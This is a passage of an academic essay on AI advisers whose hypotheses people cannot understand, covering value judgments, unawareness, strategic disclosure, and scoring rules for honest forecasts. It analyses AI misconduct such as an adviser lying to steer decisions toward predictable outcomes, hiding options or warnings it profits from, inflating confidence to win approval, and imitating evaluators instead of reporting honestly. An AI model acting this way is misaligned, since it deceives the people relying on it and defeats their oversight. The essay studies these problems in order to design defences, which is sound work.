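Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. In his example, a physician wants to give children a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus, and a veterinarian wants to give the same batch to pet monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will fail either the physician or the veterinarian. Adopting the strictest standard does not help, because the veterinarian would then reject vaccine that was good enough for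 monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let each apply their own values, as the two orchard owners did with the frost forecast.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He still counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

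An adviser whose hypotheses nobody else can understand cannot use Jeffrey's solution. The physician and the veterinarian can share one probability because both know what "free from active polio virus" means and what would happen to their patients if it were false. Without that knowledge, the probability would help them no more than "70% for H" helped the dry town.

The adviser can instead report probabilities of results, such as how likely a child is to fall ill with and without the vaccine. Jeffrey's proposal worked partly because a scientist can assess the hypothesis without knowing who will receive the vaccine. As he pointed out, nothing in the hypothesis specifies what the vaccine is for. But to forecast results, the adviser must first know who will use the vaccine, what else they could do, and which effects they care about. So before the adviser can calculate anything, someone must make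 some of the judgments that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the users.

### Coarse scales and careful wording

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion by arguing that advisers often have to convert their credences into a coarse scale, which can require a value judgment. Suppose the town recognizes only low, medium and high risk, and "high" begins at two chances in three. If the adviser's estimate moves between 64% and 69% as it does more calculations, the adviser could defend either "medium" or "high." The natural way to choose is to ask which mistake would be worse.

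Steele also strengthens Rudner's backup argument by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist may have a credence without having chosen it, but announcing a figure to a government is an act with consequences, and the scientist is responsible for it.

An AI that can report "67%" has less need for a coarse scale for probabilities, but it still has to use one for outcomes, because outcome categories are themselves coarse. It has to decide whether a crop with 80% of the usual yield counts as "thriving," and whether it still does if the soil has begun to change. A human expert who finds a category too crude can describe the case in more detail, but the AI can add only the detail that its users have the concepts to understand.

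*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that advisers can systematically avoid value judgments by stating their uncertainties explicitly and wording their findings carefully. An adviser torn between 64% and 69% could report "between 60% and 75%," which is so unlikely to be wrong that the consequences of a mistake hardly matter. Careful wording removes much of the difficulty with numbers, but the adviser still has to decide how wide to make the range, since "between 5% and 95%" would be safer but useless.

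Reporting a wider range helps less when the outcomes are categories. The equivalent would be a warning that "thrives" may include something the farmers would dislike, but the AI still has to judge what people value in order to choose which warnings to give.

Betz holds up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments, but its practice is less consistent than he suggests. Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the likelihoods in these reports are neither all frequencies, as in classical statistics, nor all credences, as in Bayesian statistics. A policymaker who reads that something is "likely" therefore cannot tell from the word alone which kind of probability it expresses.

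*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of methods adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand how the uncertainty is expressed. Tomorrow's frost forecast may meet both conditions, but a forecast of how farmers will feel in thirty years about a change they cannot yet imagine probably meets neither.

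### Who sets up the decision

Jeffrey's division of labor assumes that somebody has already said which hypothesis matters. A talk at the 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP) challenged this assumption. Scientists who advise governments also help decide which policies, states of the world and outcomes are worth considering, and may have to supply the utilities. They therefore make some of the value judgments even if they report only credences.

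*Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) describes those roles using a decision table, decision theorists' grid of options, possible states and results. Philosophers have concentrated on the probabilities of the states, but scientists also contribute to the rest of the table. They propose options such as carbon capture and storage, judge which measures would work, and supply the simplified scenarios through which officials understand the problem. This matters in a democracy because voters did not choose the scientists, whose values may differ from the public's. Voters would have even less reason to assume that an AI shared their values.

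Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that advisers cannot in practice solve this problem by disclosing their values so that users can correct for them, because values cannot be "packaged for transfer." Suppose you ask an expert whether you can cross the street before a truck arrives. A "yes" combines the expert's estimate of when the truck will arrive with a view of how much worse it is to be hit than to wait, and the expert may be unable to separate the two. There are also too many values to list. A faulty belt buckle might embarrass someone in a classroom or kill a mountaineer, so how bad it is to be wrong about the buckle depends on everything people might do with the belt.

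An AI could partly get around this, because its users can ask it to repeat the calculation with a different horizon or threshold and compare the results. They would see how much the choice matters without a list of the values behind it. But they can only do this for choices they know about.

### Possibilities that people cannot conceive of

Economists use the term "unawareness" for being unable to conceive of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. The people of the dry town are unaware of germs in this sense, because they have never had the idea of them. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, notes that people can still realize there are things they cannot conceive of, and can form beliefs about how often they will meet something new.

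One rule that Schipper analyzes gives the chance that the next item will be of a new kind as

(α × k + θ) / (T + θ)

where T is the number of items so far and k is the number of times a new kind has appeared. The parameter θ reflects how much novelty a person expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty makes them expect more. Suppose the farmers have tried nine technologies, and four of them had a kind of side effect that nobody had seen before. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance that the next technology will have a new kind of side effect is (2 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The farmers can calculate this without any idea of what the side effect might be, but the rule does not tell them how bad it would be.

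Telling people about a new possibility changes what they can think about as well as what they believe. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) represents a person's vague idea of what they are missing with placeholders called "shadow propositions." The AI's warning that the soil might change "in a way that you have no word for" gives the farmers something like a placeholder. When people learn of a specific new possibility, they have to decide which placeholder it corresponds to. Suppose the farmers suspect that the microbe has one harmful and one harmless side effect, neither of which they can describe, and a chemist then names one of them. They might think it 30% likely that the named effect is the harmful one, but their earlier beliefs don't determine that number.

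In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how beliefs should change in such cases. Under their rule, called "reverse Bayesianism," the possibilities people already knew about keep the same relative likelihoods when a new one is added. Suppose the town blames its sickness on bad air (60%) or bad food (40%), then learns about germs in water and gives that explanation 50%. Bad air should fall to 30% and bad food to 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

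Halpern and Piermont object that the existence of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, someone who watches a colleague behave strangely may conclude that the colleague is irrational. If the observer then discovers a consideration they had never thought of, they may suspect that the colleague had good reasons. The town might similarly reason that if something invisible can spoil water, it can probably spoil food too, which would make bad food more likely relative to bad air.

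The effect also depends on how people divide an old category. In an example from *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021), a patient gives three diseases, A, B and C, probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. If the patient divides C's 25% equally between the variants, ruling out C2 removes 12.5 points. He then scales up the rest, so that A rises to about 57%, B to 29% and C1 to 14%. If he had thought C2 four times as common as C1, A would have risen to 62.5%, but in both cases A stays twice as likely as B.

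This stability disappears if the new information cuts across all the old categories. Suppose the farmers learn that their soil has a certain property, and that crops can thrive or fail with or without it. Piermont's rule then allows their probability of a thriving crop to move from 78% to almost any other value. An AI that introduces such a distinction must also explain how it relates to the outcomes people know, and that explanation could change their minds more than the distinction itself.

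### What experts have reason to disclose

If people know what an adviser could have told them, they can draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Halpern and Piermont give the example of restaurants with health grades from A to F. Customers who know the system will assume that a restaurant with no grade in its window did not get an A. Restaurants with a B then have a reason to display it, so that customers don't assume a lower grade, and the same reasoning applies to each lower grade until only the worst restaurants display nothing. But a customer who has never heard of the grades learns nothing from an empty window. A restaurant might even hide a B from such customers, in case they think it is a failing grade.

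People who have never thought of boiling their water will not wonder why the adviser left it off the list of options. If they had known about it, they might have learned something useful from the omission.

Experts may disclose a possibility only when they benefit from doing so. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study a buyer who does not know all the costs that a contractor might have. Contractors with the highest possible costs will tell her about those costs if she has never thought of them, because otherwise she will not offer them an acceptable contract. But if she has never thought of the lowest possible costs, no contractor will mention them, since she would then expect to pay less. An AI that benefited from people choosing a particular plan would have a similar reason to mention only the possibilities that favored that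 plan.

Economists have started to test these theories in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues ran an experiment on reverse Bayesianism in 2022, and Li and Schipper (2025) tested the prediction that the reasoning about silence fails when people do not know what a sender could have disclosed.

### Paying an expert to reveal options

In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2024) designed a procedure for getting an expert to reveal options the other party has never thought of. In his example, an investor hires a broker to choose among three assets. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, but the investor has never thought about exchange rates and so cannot ask for a plan that depends on them. The table shows what each asset is worth to the investor and to the broker.

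| Asset | Investor, favorable rate | Investor, unfavorable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

On his own, the investor picks asset B, which is worth 3 to him on average and 2 to the broker. If the broker told him about exchange rates, he would choose A when the rate was favorable and B otherwise. That would be worth 5 to him but only 1 to her, so she doesn't tell him.

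Under Piermont's mechanism, the investor promises not to change the plan without the broker's consent. They then proceed as follows:

1. The investor commits to the best plan he can currently describe, which is asset B.
2. The broker either reveals something new or stops. If she stops, the current plan takes effect.
3. After a revelation, the investor proposes a new plan. If the broker accepts, it replaces the old one and they return to step 2. If she refuses, the old plan takes effect.

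Because the broker can always refuse, revealing the exchange rate cannot make her worse off. The investor now looks for the best plan that gives her at least 2, which is to hold C when the rate is favorable and B when it is not. This is worth 4 to him and 3 to her, so both are better off than before. The investor does not have to guess what else the broker might know. Piermont proves that a cautious decision-maker should propose the best acceptable plan at each step, as if there were nothing more to learn.

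The broker can profit by revealing information in stages. Suppose the investor has not heard of asset B either, so he starts with A, which is worth 2 to him and nothing to her. If she reveals everything at once, he gets 5 and she gets 1. If she first mentions B and waits for him to adopt it, then mentions exchange rates, he gets 4 and she gets 3. The investor ends up knowing everything in both cases, but he gets less in the second because he adopted B before he knew about exchange rates.

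The mechanism would suit an AI adviser in one respect, because it works on options, which people can often understand without understanding the hypotheses behind them. The AI could reveal "boil the water" to a town that has never heard of germs. It would need an inducement to do so only if it had preferences about the outcome. In that case, the town would have to give the AI a veto over any change to the current plan.

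Piermont shows that any scheme that gets an expert to reveal everything voluntarily is equivalent to some version of this mechanism, so no scheme can guarantee full disclosure if the decision-maker cannot make the promise credibly. He doubts, for example, that a politician drafting a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft.

The mechanism can also fail if each side knows of an option that the other does not. Suppose both know a plan worth nothing to either of them. The town also knows a plan worth 1 to itself and 2 to the adviser, while the adviser knows one worth 2 to the town and 1 to itself. If both reveal their plans and they adopt the town's, the town gets 1. It would have got 2 by concealing its plan, because they would then have adopted the adviser's. The adviser has the same incentive to conceal its plan if that is the one they would adopt. No rule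 for choosing between the two plans removes the incentive for both sides.

The most serious limit for illegible hypotheses is Piermont's assumption that new information does not change the value of plans people could already describe. The investor did not know about exchange rates, but he knew what each asset was worth on average. The farmers, however, put the wrong value on a thriving crop, as Jeffrey's averaging showed, so they would start from the wrong plan and might reject a better one.

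### Contesting a list that the AI wrote

A defender of consequence reports can reply that these choices are at least visible. People in the dry town can ask why the report stops at the first autumn, even if they can't dispute the adviser's credence in a bacterium. Institutions can also give people a say before the experts begin. According to INGSA's (2023) case study of the IPCC, government representatives approve both the outlines and the final content of its reports.

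The reply is convincing for time horizons and for thresholds based on probability. People can ask for deaths after one, three and ten years, or for every result with a chance above 1%, and an AI can easily produce these versions. People can also contest how results are grouped, as long as they have words for the parts. A parent could ask how many of the dead would be children. But farmers couldn't ask how many of the thriving crops would come with the soil change, because they have no words for that change.

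Options are harder to contest, because people can't see which ones were left out. Suppose the AI considers 200 ways of supplying the town with water and presents the three with the fewest expected deaths. Those three have 2, 3 and 4 expected deaths, and each would need so many workers that half the harvest would rot. Another plan has 5 expected deaths and would save the whole harvest, but the AI left it out because it ranked the plans by deaths alone. The townspeople can choose among the three, but the AI has already decided for them how to weigh lives against food.

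The town can still catch this, because anyone who notices that all three plans ruin the harvest can ask for one that does not. But if the plans instead all caused a change that people had no word for, nobody would notice the pattern or know what to ask for. The town can therefore correct the AI's list only where people's concepts capture the differences that the illegible hypotheses make.

Letting people write the first list would make the AI's additions and deletions easy to see. The AI would still have to add options, because the townspeople's own list left out boiling the water. Showing them all 200 options would avoid the AI's selection, but few people could compare that many, and whoever shortened the list would face the same choices.

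A second adviser could look for what the first one left out. Piermont describes a proposal by Herweg and Schmidt (2020) that uses competition between sellers to reveal design flaws the buyer has not thought of. Francetich and Schipper point out that the proposal depends on being able to verify the flaws afterward, and that in practice the parties to a contract often disagree about them. The town could verify a rival adviser's proposal to boil the water by counting how many people fell sick. But if the rival warned that the microbe would change the soil in a way that farmers had no word for, the farmers would have only the two AIs' conflicting claims to go on.

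## Checking the reports and rewarding honest ones

Farmers who hear conflicting claims from two AIs could ask which has the better record, and developers could reward AIs for honest reports during training. Statisticians have known since 1950 how to reward honest forecasts of events that the forecaster cannot influence. Honest advice is harder to reward, because a forecast about an option affects whether anyone tries it.

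### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule is a payment or training score under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true probabilities. Glenn Brier published the best-known one in 1950. It charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast f and the result y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

penalty = (f − y)²

Suppose the dry town's adviser believes there is a 70% chance that a dozen more people will fall sick by Sunday. If it reports 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 90%, the average rises to 0.25. In general, when the true probability is p, the average penalty is

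(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

An honest forecast makes the first term zero. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest at 50%. The forecaster can't change it as long as the forecast doesn't affect what happens.

### When the forecast decides what happens

An adviser can reduce that second term by steering people toward an option with a predictable result. Suppose that in a wetter year the adviser's credence in the bacterium is only 10%. Leaving the well open then has a 10% chance of killing 50 people, or 5 expected deaths. Closing it still kills 10 for certain, so the town should leave it open.

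The adviser forecasts the chance of 50 deaths under each option, and the town scores it with the Brier penalty on the forecast for the option the town chooses. Honest forecasts lead the town to leave the well open, for an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the adviser instead claims that an open well has a 70% chance of killing 50 people, the town closes it. The adviser's forecast of 0% for the closed well is then correct, so its penalty is zero. The lie causes five extra deaths on average, and nobody can detect it because nobody sees what would have happened if the well had stayed open.

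*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% leads to the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the smallest penalty, but the patient then doesn't get the extra care.

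The hospital could ask for a separate forecast for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this makes a correct answer possible if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of option. But a false forecast may still get a lower penalty than the correct one. Suppose the honest forecasts are a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. The hospital then gives the care, and the average penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the care would push the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the average penalty falls to 0.09.

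Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the results of each option and the organizer cancels all bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. The company pays traders for improving the forecast of the option it picks. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing, having not improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point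 for the correction.

### What a score can reward

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the limits of such payments. In their model, an expert recommends an option and forecasts its outcomes. The decision-maker follows the recommendation and pays according to the forecast and the observed outcome. A payment rule is proper if honesty maximizes the expert's expected payment, whatever the expert believes. A flat fee meets this condition, so they also ask when a dishonest report would have a strictly lower expected payment.

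They prove that a proper rule can strictly reward the expert for recommending the best option and for stating that option's expected utility, but for nothing else about its outcomes. Apart from edge cases, any two forecasts that imply the same expected utility must receive the same average reward. So no proper rule can reward the expert for correctly reporting the variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

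Their counterexample uses a version of the Brier score for any number of outcomes, in which higher is better:

score = 2P(ω) − Σ P(ω′)²

Here P(ω) is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome that occurred, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Suppose the best option leads to one of m equally likely outcomes. An honest expert gives each a probability of 1/m and scores 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m. Another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome, so an honest forecast of it scores 2 − 1 = 1. With ten outcomes, the expert scores 0.1 for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert will recommend the bad option and forecast its outcome honestly.

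A smaller reward for accuracy does not solve this in general. However small the reward, two options could be close enough in utility that it tips the recommendation toward the more predictable one.

This is a problem for consequence reports, because outcome probabilities were supposed to be their main advantage over a recommendation. In the farmers' example, a forecast with a 22% risk of a failed crop and one with no such risk (56% thriving, 44% middling) can both have an expected utility of 78. A proper rule rewards an AI equally for either forecast, so the AI has no incentive to lie about the risk or to get it right. The problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible outcomes, because the expected utility then determines the probability.

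It also disappears if people know that their options are far apart in expected utility. Boeken and colleagues prove that a bonus for accuracy is safe if it never exceeds the smallest difference in expected utility between any two options. Using the microbe scores 18 points more than holding back. If the farmers knew in advance that the gap was more than 10 points, they could offer a bonus of up to 10 for accurate details, and the AI would still lose by recommending the worse option. But people who need advice rarely know how large the gap is.

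Experimental economists face a related problem when they ask people how confident they are in a choice, because paying for the answer may distort the choice. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) identifies the conditions under which researchers can reward such answers without distorting the choice.

### Shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. A share pays in proportion to the utility of the outcome, so an expert who owns some does best by recommending the best option. If the price rises with each share bought, the expert buys until the next one costs more than it is worth, so the number of shares bought reveals the expected utility.

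Suppose the farmers offer the AI 100 shares, the first at a price of 1, the second at 2, and so on. Each share pays 100 if the crop thrives and nothing if it fails. An AI that recommends using the microbe expects 78 from each share, so it buys 78 of them, breaking even on the last, and expects a total profit of 3,003. If it recommended holding back, it would expect 60 from each share and a total profit of 1,770. Buying 90 shares to look more confident would lower its expected profit by 78, because each of the last 12 shares costs more than the 78 it expects back. For an AI in training, the money could be reward.

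With several experts, the decision-maker must also forbid short-selling, or some experts would profit from failure. The decision-maker also cannot pay experts for how far they move the forecast, as a prediction market does. Experts must earn the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility, even if one overturns everything people believed about the options and the other leaves those beliefs unchanged.

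The shares pay according to measured utility, and the measure may be wrong. The farmers' measure gives a thriving crop 100 points whether or not the soil has changed. The AI's shares are therefore worth 78 each if the farmers use the microbe, even though the true score, counting the soil change, is 51. If the AI warned the farmers about the soil and persuaded them to hold back, it would lose 1,233 points of profit. An AI without shares might fail to mention the soil because nobody had asked about it, but owning shares gives it a reason to keep quiet.

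Hudson objects that this approach requires people to specify their utility function, and that it can fail if the outcome changes what they value or their ability to report it. People only have to rate the one outcome that occurs, which is easier than specifying a whole utility function. But the worry about changed values is serious, because an option that slowly made people easier to please would pay its shareholders very well.

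### Choosing at random

Another remedy is to test every option some of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about all the options only if each has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each expert's honest report their single best one.

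The decision-maker then divides each score by the probability of the option that was taken, so the score for an option that had a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if every question might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for more.

Suppose the town has a 99% chance of taking the option that looks better and a 1% chance of taking the other. An honest adviser's average penalty is 0.09 for the open well plus 0 for the closed one. If the adviser claims that the open well has a 70% chance of killing 50 people, the town usually closes it. But 1% of the time the town leaves it open, and the adviser's penalty in that case averages (0.7 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.45. The town multiplies this penalty by 100, which offsets the 1% chance of incurring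 it, so the adviser's average penalty over both cases is 0.45, five times the honest adviser's.

The drawback is that the town must sometimes do what it believes is worse. With an honest adviser, closing the well 1% of the time leads to an average of 0.05 more deaths per decision, which a town might accept for the sake of good forecasts. Releasing a microbe that everyone expects to ruin the soil is harder to justify. As Hudson points out, people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and if its probability is tiny, training needs an enormous amount of data.

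Decision markets also need traders. The essay *where are all the decision markets* observes that millions of people have opinions about an election, but only a few know enough to bet sensibly on one company's product strategy, and the organizer has to put up enough money to attract them. For a decision that depends on hypotheses people cannot understand, the only well-informed traders would be AIs.

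### Competing forecasters

Hudson avoids the need for random choice by having forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering people toward a predictable option, because that makes the task easier for its rivals too.

Suppose the town consults two AIs, uses the more favorable forecast for each option, and picks the option that looks better. If only one AI exaggerates the danger of the open well, the town ignores that forecast. If both claim a 70% chance of 50 deaths, the town closes the well, both AIs forecast the result perfectly, and both score zero. But either AI could do better by switching to the honest 10%. The town would then leave the well open, and the honest AI would have an average penalty of 0.09 against its rival's 0.45, for a gain of 0.36.

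Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for every forecaster to report honestly, meaning that no forecaster gains by changing its report if the others don't change theirs. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the option they would have picked if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve that. The method also works for long lists of options. By repeatedly splitting the list in two and keeping the better half, a town could find the best of 200 water plans in about eight comparisons.

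Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. Networks trained only for their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker. Their accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. Networks trained on the competitive score kept improving on both measures. Competitive training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to do it.

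The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real AIs do not. The proofs also show a strict incentive to be honest only about the option that people take, though a forecaster that tells too large a lie about another option gives its rival a chance to profit.

Competition does not settle which outcomes the forecasters should cover. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) looks for the simplest grouping of outcomes that leads to the same decision as full information. In its example, merging "exceeds target" with "meets target" does not change the decision, but also merging "minor failure" with "major failure" does. Since people take only one action, they cannot tell whether they missed something important about the others. For the farmers, an adequate grouping would have to separate thriving crops with the soil change from thriving crops without it. Two honest AIs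 asked only about crops could both leave out that distinction.

### Advisers that do not know what their users want

Oesterheld and Conitzer's result depends on the expert knowing which outcomes the decision-maker values equally. Suppose the farmers keep their values secret. They ask the AI for the probability of every outcome under each option, calculate the expected utilities, choose an option, and sell the AI shares based on the figure they calculated. The AI then does not know which false probabilities would give the same expected utility as the true ones. If the farmers privately value a middling crop at 20 instead of 50, a false report of 56% thriving and 44% middling comes to about 65 instead of 78, and the AI ends up with too few shares. The AI also cannot tell which option they will choose, so it has a reason to be accurate about all of them.

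This secrecy would be hard to keep, since any capable AI can guess that a town prefers fewer deaths. Secrecy would also make it harder for the AI to warn people about hidden differences within an outcome category, because the AI needs to know what people value to give such warnings.

Partial secrecy also helps when forecasts are ranges. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 50% and 70% has no single expected score, and so may be unable to say which report is best. Several researchers had proved that no fixed scoring rule can strictly reward such a forecaster for reporting its true range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) avoids this problem by having the decision-maker tell the forecaster how likely they are to use the range in each of several ways, such as averaging or planning for the worst case, and then pick one at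 random for the scoring. The decision-maker reveals only these probabilities because a forecaster who knew the exact method could tailor its report to it. People could use this approach to reward an adviser for giving a range that reflects its real uncertainty. But the forecasts in the paper's model concern events such as rain, which the decision does not influence.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

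So far we have assumed that the adviser cares only about its score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier considers experts who also care about the decision, such as a division head who gains influence if the company funds a certain product. The company can pay these experts so as to cancel what they would gain by misleading it, but this guarantees honesty only if the company knows exactly what they stand to gain. If it knows roughly, it can still limit how far their reports stray from the truth.

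Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies a manager whose demand forecast and stake in the firm's expansion are both private. If the same two stakes are possible at every forecast, a firm that asks only for the forecast can keep it perfectly truthful only by ignoring it when deciding whether to expand. The firm does better by asking about the stake as well. In one of Cowgill's contracts, the manager pays the firm one unit if it expands and demand is low. A manager who values the expansion at 0.5 and sees a 70% chance of high demand expects to gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so she wants the firm to expand. At a 40% chance, she would expect to lose 0.1, so she does not want it to.

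Training can give an AI something like a stake in whether people approve its plans. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyzes AI agents that must state their confidence before acting. People approve an action only if the stated confidence meets a threshold, and training rewards both accurate confidence and approved actions. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the true chance of success is 70%. Claiming 90% instead of 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average Brier penalty, so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than 0.04 on the same scale. An AI that developers reward both for accurate reports and for getting its plans accepted would have the same incentive.

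### Checking claims about the value of information

Claims about the value of information are easier to check because they partly concern evidence that the advice does not influence. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the decision-maker may see some evidence before choosing. A proper rule can use the Brier score to strictly reward honest forecasts of that evidence without giving the expert a reason to distort the recommendation.

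Suppose the AI reports a 30% chance that a test would change its advice. People can run the test, see whether the advice changes, and score the forecast. Among 200 independent tests with the same forecast, the advice should change 60 times, give or take 13. If it changed only 30 times, the AI would be overestimating how often these tests change its advice.

An AI could cheat by changing its advice for no good reason. To prevent this, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the expert state in advance what it will recommend after each possible result. For the trial with two plots, the AI would say, "There is an 8% chance that both plots fail. If they do, don't use the microbe. Otherwise, use it." The 8% is then a forecast about the plots, so the AI cannot make it come true by changing its advice.

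The value of a test depends on how often it changes the advice and how much better the new advice is. A test that changed the advice half the time would be worth nothing if the options were always equally good. The farmers can check the size of the gain by running the test in a randomly chosen half of many similar cases and comparing the results with those in the other half. Choosing at random here carries little risk, since skipping a test is rarely a disaster.

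People also have to run some of the tests that the AI considers useless, because otherwise its low ratings go unchecked, just like forecasts for options that nobody takes. Even then, the check only covers what the AI counts as a reason to change its advice. If it advises the farmers according to their own categories, it can truthfully say that a test for hypothesis 3 has no chance of changing its advice. That claim would pass every check, although the test is worth 15 points once the soil change counts.

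### Rare, distant and irreversible outcomes

All of these methods need results to compare with the forecasts, and finding small errors takes many results. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ². Catching an AI that exaggerates by 1 percentage point therefore takes about 100 times as many cases as catching one that exaggerates by 10.

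Disasters are usually rare, so even a large relative error in their estimated probability is a small absolute one. Suppose an AI puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The error adds only 0.00008 to its average Brier penalty, and there is a 37% chance that 100 such decisions will pass without a disaster. People could pool forecasts about different kinds of disaster to get more data, but only by assuming that the AI is equally reliable about all of them.

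The results of long-range forecasts arrive too late to be useful. If the AI forecasts how farmers will feel about their soil in thirty years, its developers will probably have replaced it long before anyone can score the forecast. Some economists have designed markets that settle bets without waiting for the outcome, by comparing forecasters. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets reward honest reporting only if the forecasters share a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probabilities if they had seen the same evidence. People are unlikely to share a prior with an AI whose hypotheses they can't understand. Two copies of one AI might share a prior, but they would probably make the same mistakes.

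An irreversible outcome happens only once, and penalizing the forecaster afterward does not undo it. Random choice does not help, because it would sometimes cause the outcome people want to avoid. Hudson notes that a dead person is more predictable than a live one, so rewarding accuracy could even make matters worse.

People would probably judge an AI by the frequent forecasts they can soon check, and trust its other forecasts on that basis. A good record of forecasting crops and sickness is some evidence that the AI understands the world well, but weaker evidence that it will report honestly when nobody can check.

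### Honest answers where nobody can check

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on training AIs to be honest in such cases. In one of their examples, developers train an AI to answer questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining, which nobody recorded but the AI may be able to infer. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most likely to be true.

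Training can fail to distinguish an honest AI, which gives its own best guess, from one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty without making a mistake, and both AIs learn to match the labels. When they later examine code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest AI says the code is faulty, while the other says it is correct because the engineer would think so.

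By their main theorem, an AI trained on perfect feedback may still imitate the evaluator. This can happen if the evaluator would make mistakes in situations outside training and the training method does not favor one top-performing AI over another. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training, and the AI can learn their pattern, then every AI that performs as well as possible is an imitator. Random mistakes do less harm, because the AI cannot learn to predict them.

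The theorem shows that training may fail, but not how likely failure is. A real training method may favor one kind of AI over the other. Christiano feared that it would favor the imitator, which needs no separate translation map. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

A good scoring rule rewards honesty only when somebody can observe the result and award the score. Friedl and colleagues want an AI that stays honest even if nobody will ever do this, so a scoring rule does not remove the problem.

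Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. This sets aside the problem of differing concepts, though they do ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model of the world. Illegible hypotheses therefore fall outside the theorem. Consequence reports come closer to meeting its assumptions because they use human terms, so the theorem's limits apply to them even if every outcome category has a sound translation.

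Suppose developers train the dry town's adviser on records from towns with accurate death registers. They then send it to a town where officials hide most of the deaths. An honest adviser would forecast 35 deaths if the well stays open. An imitator would forecast 12, the number that will appear in the register. The two perform identically in training, but in the new town the imitator will seem the better forecaster.

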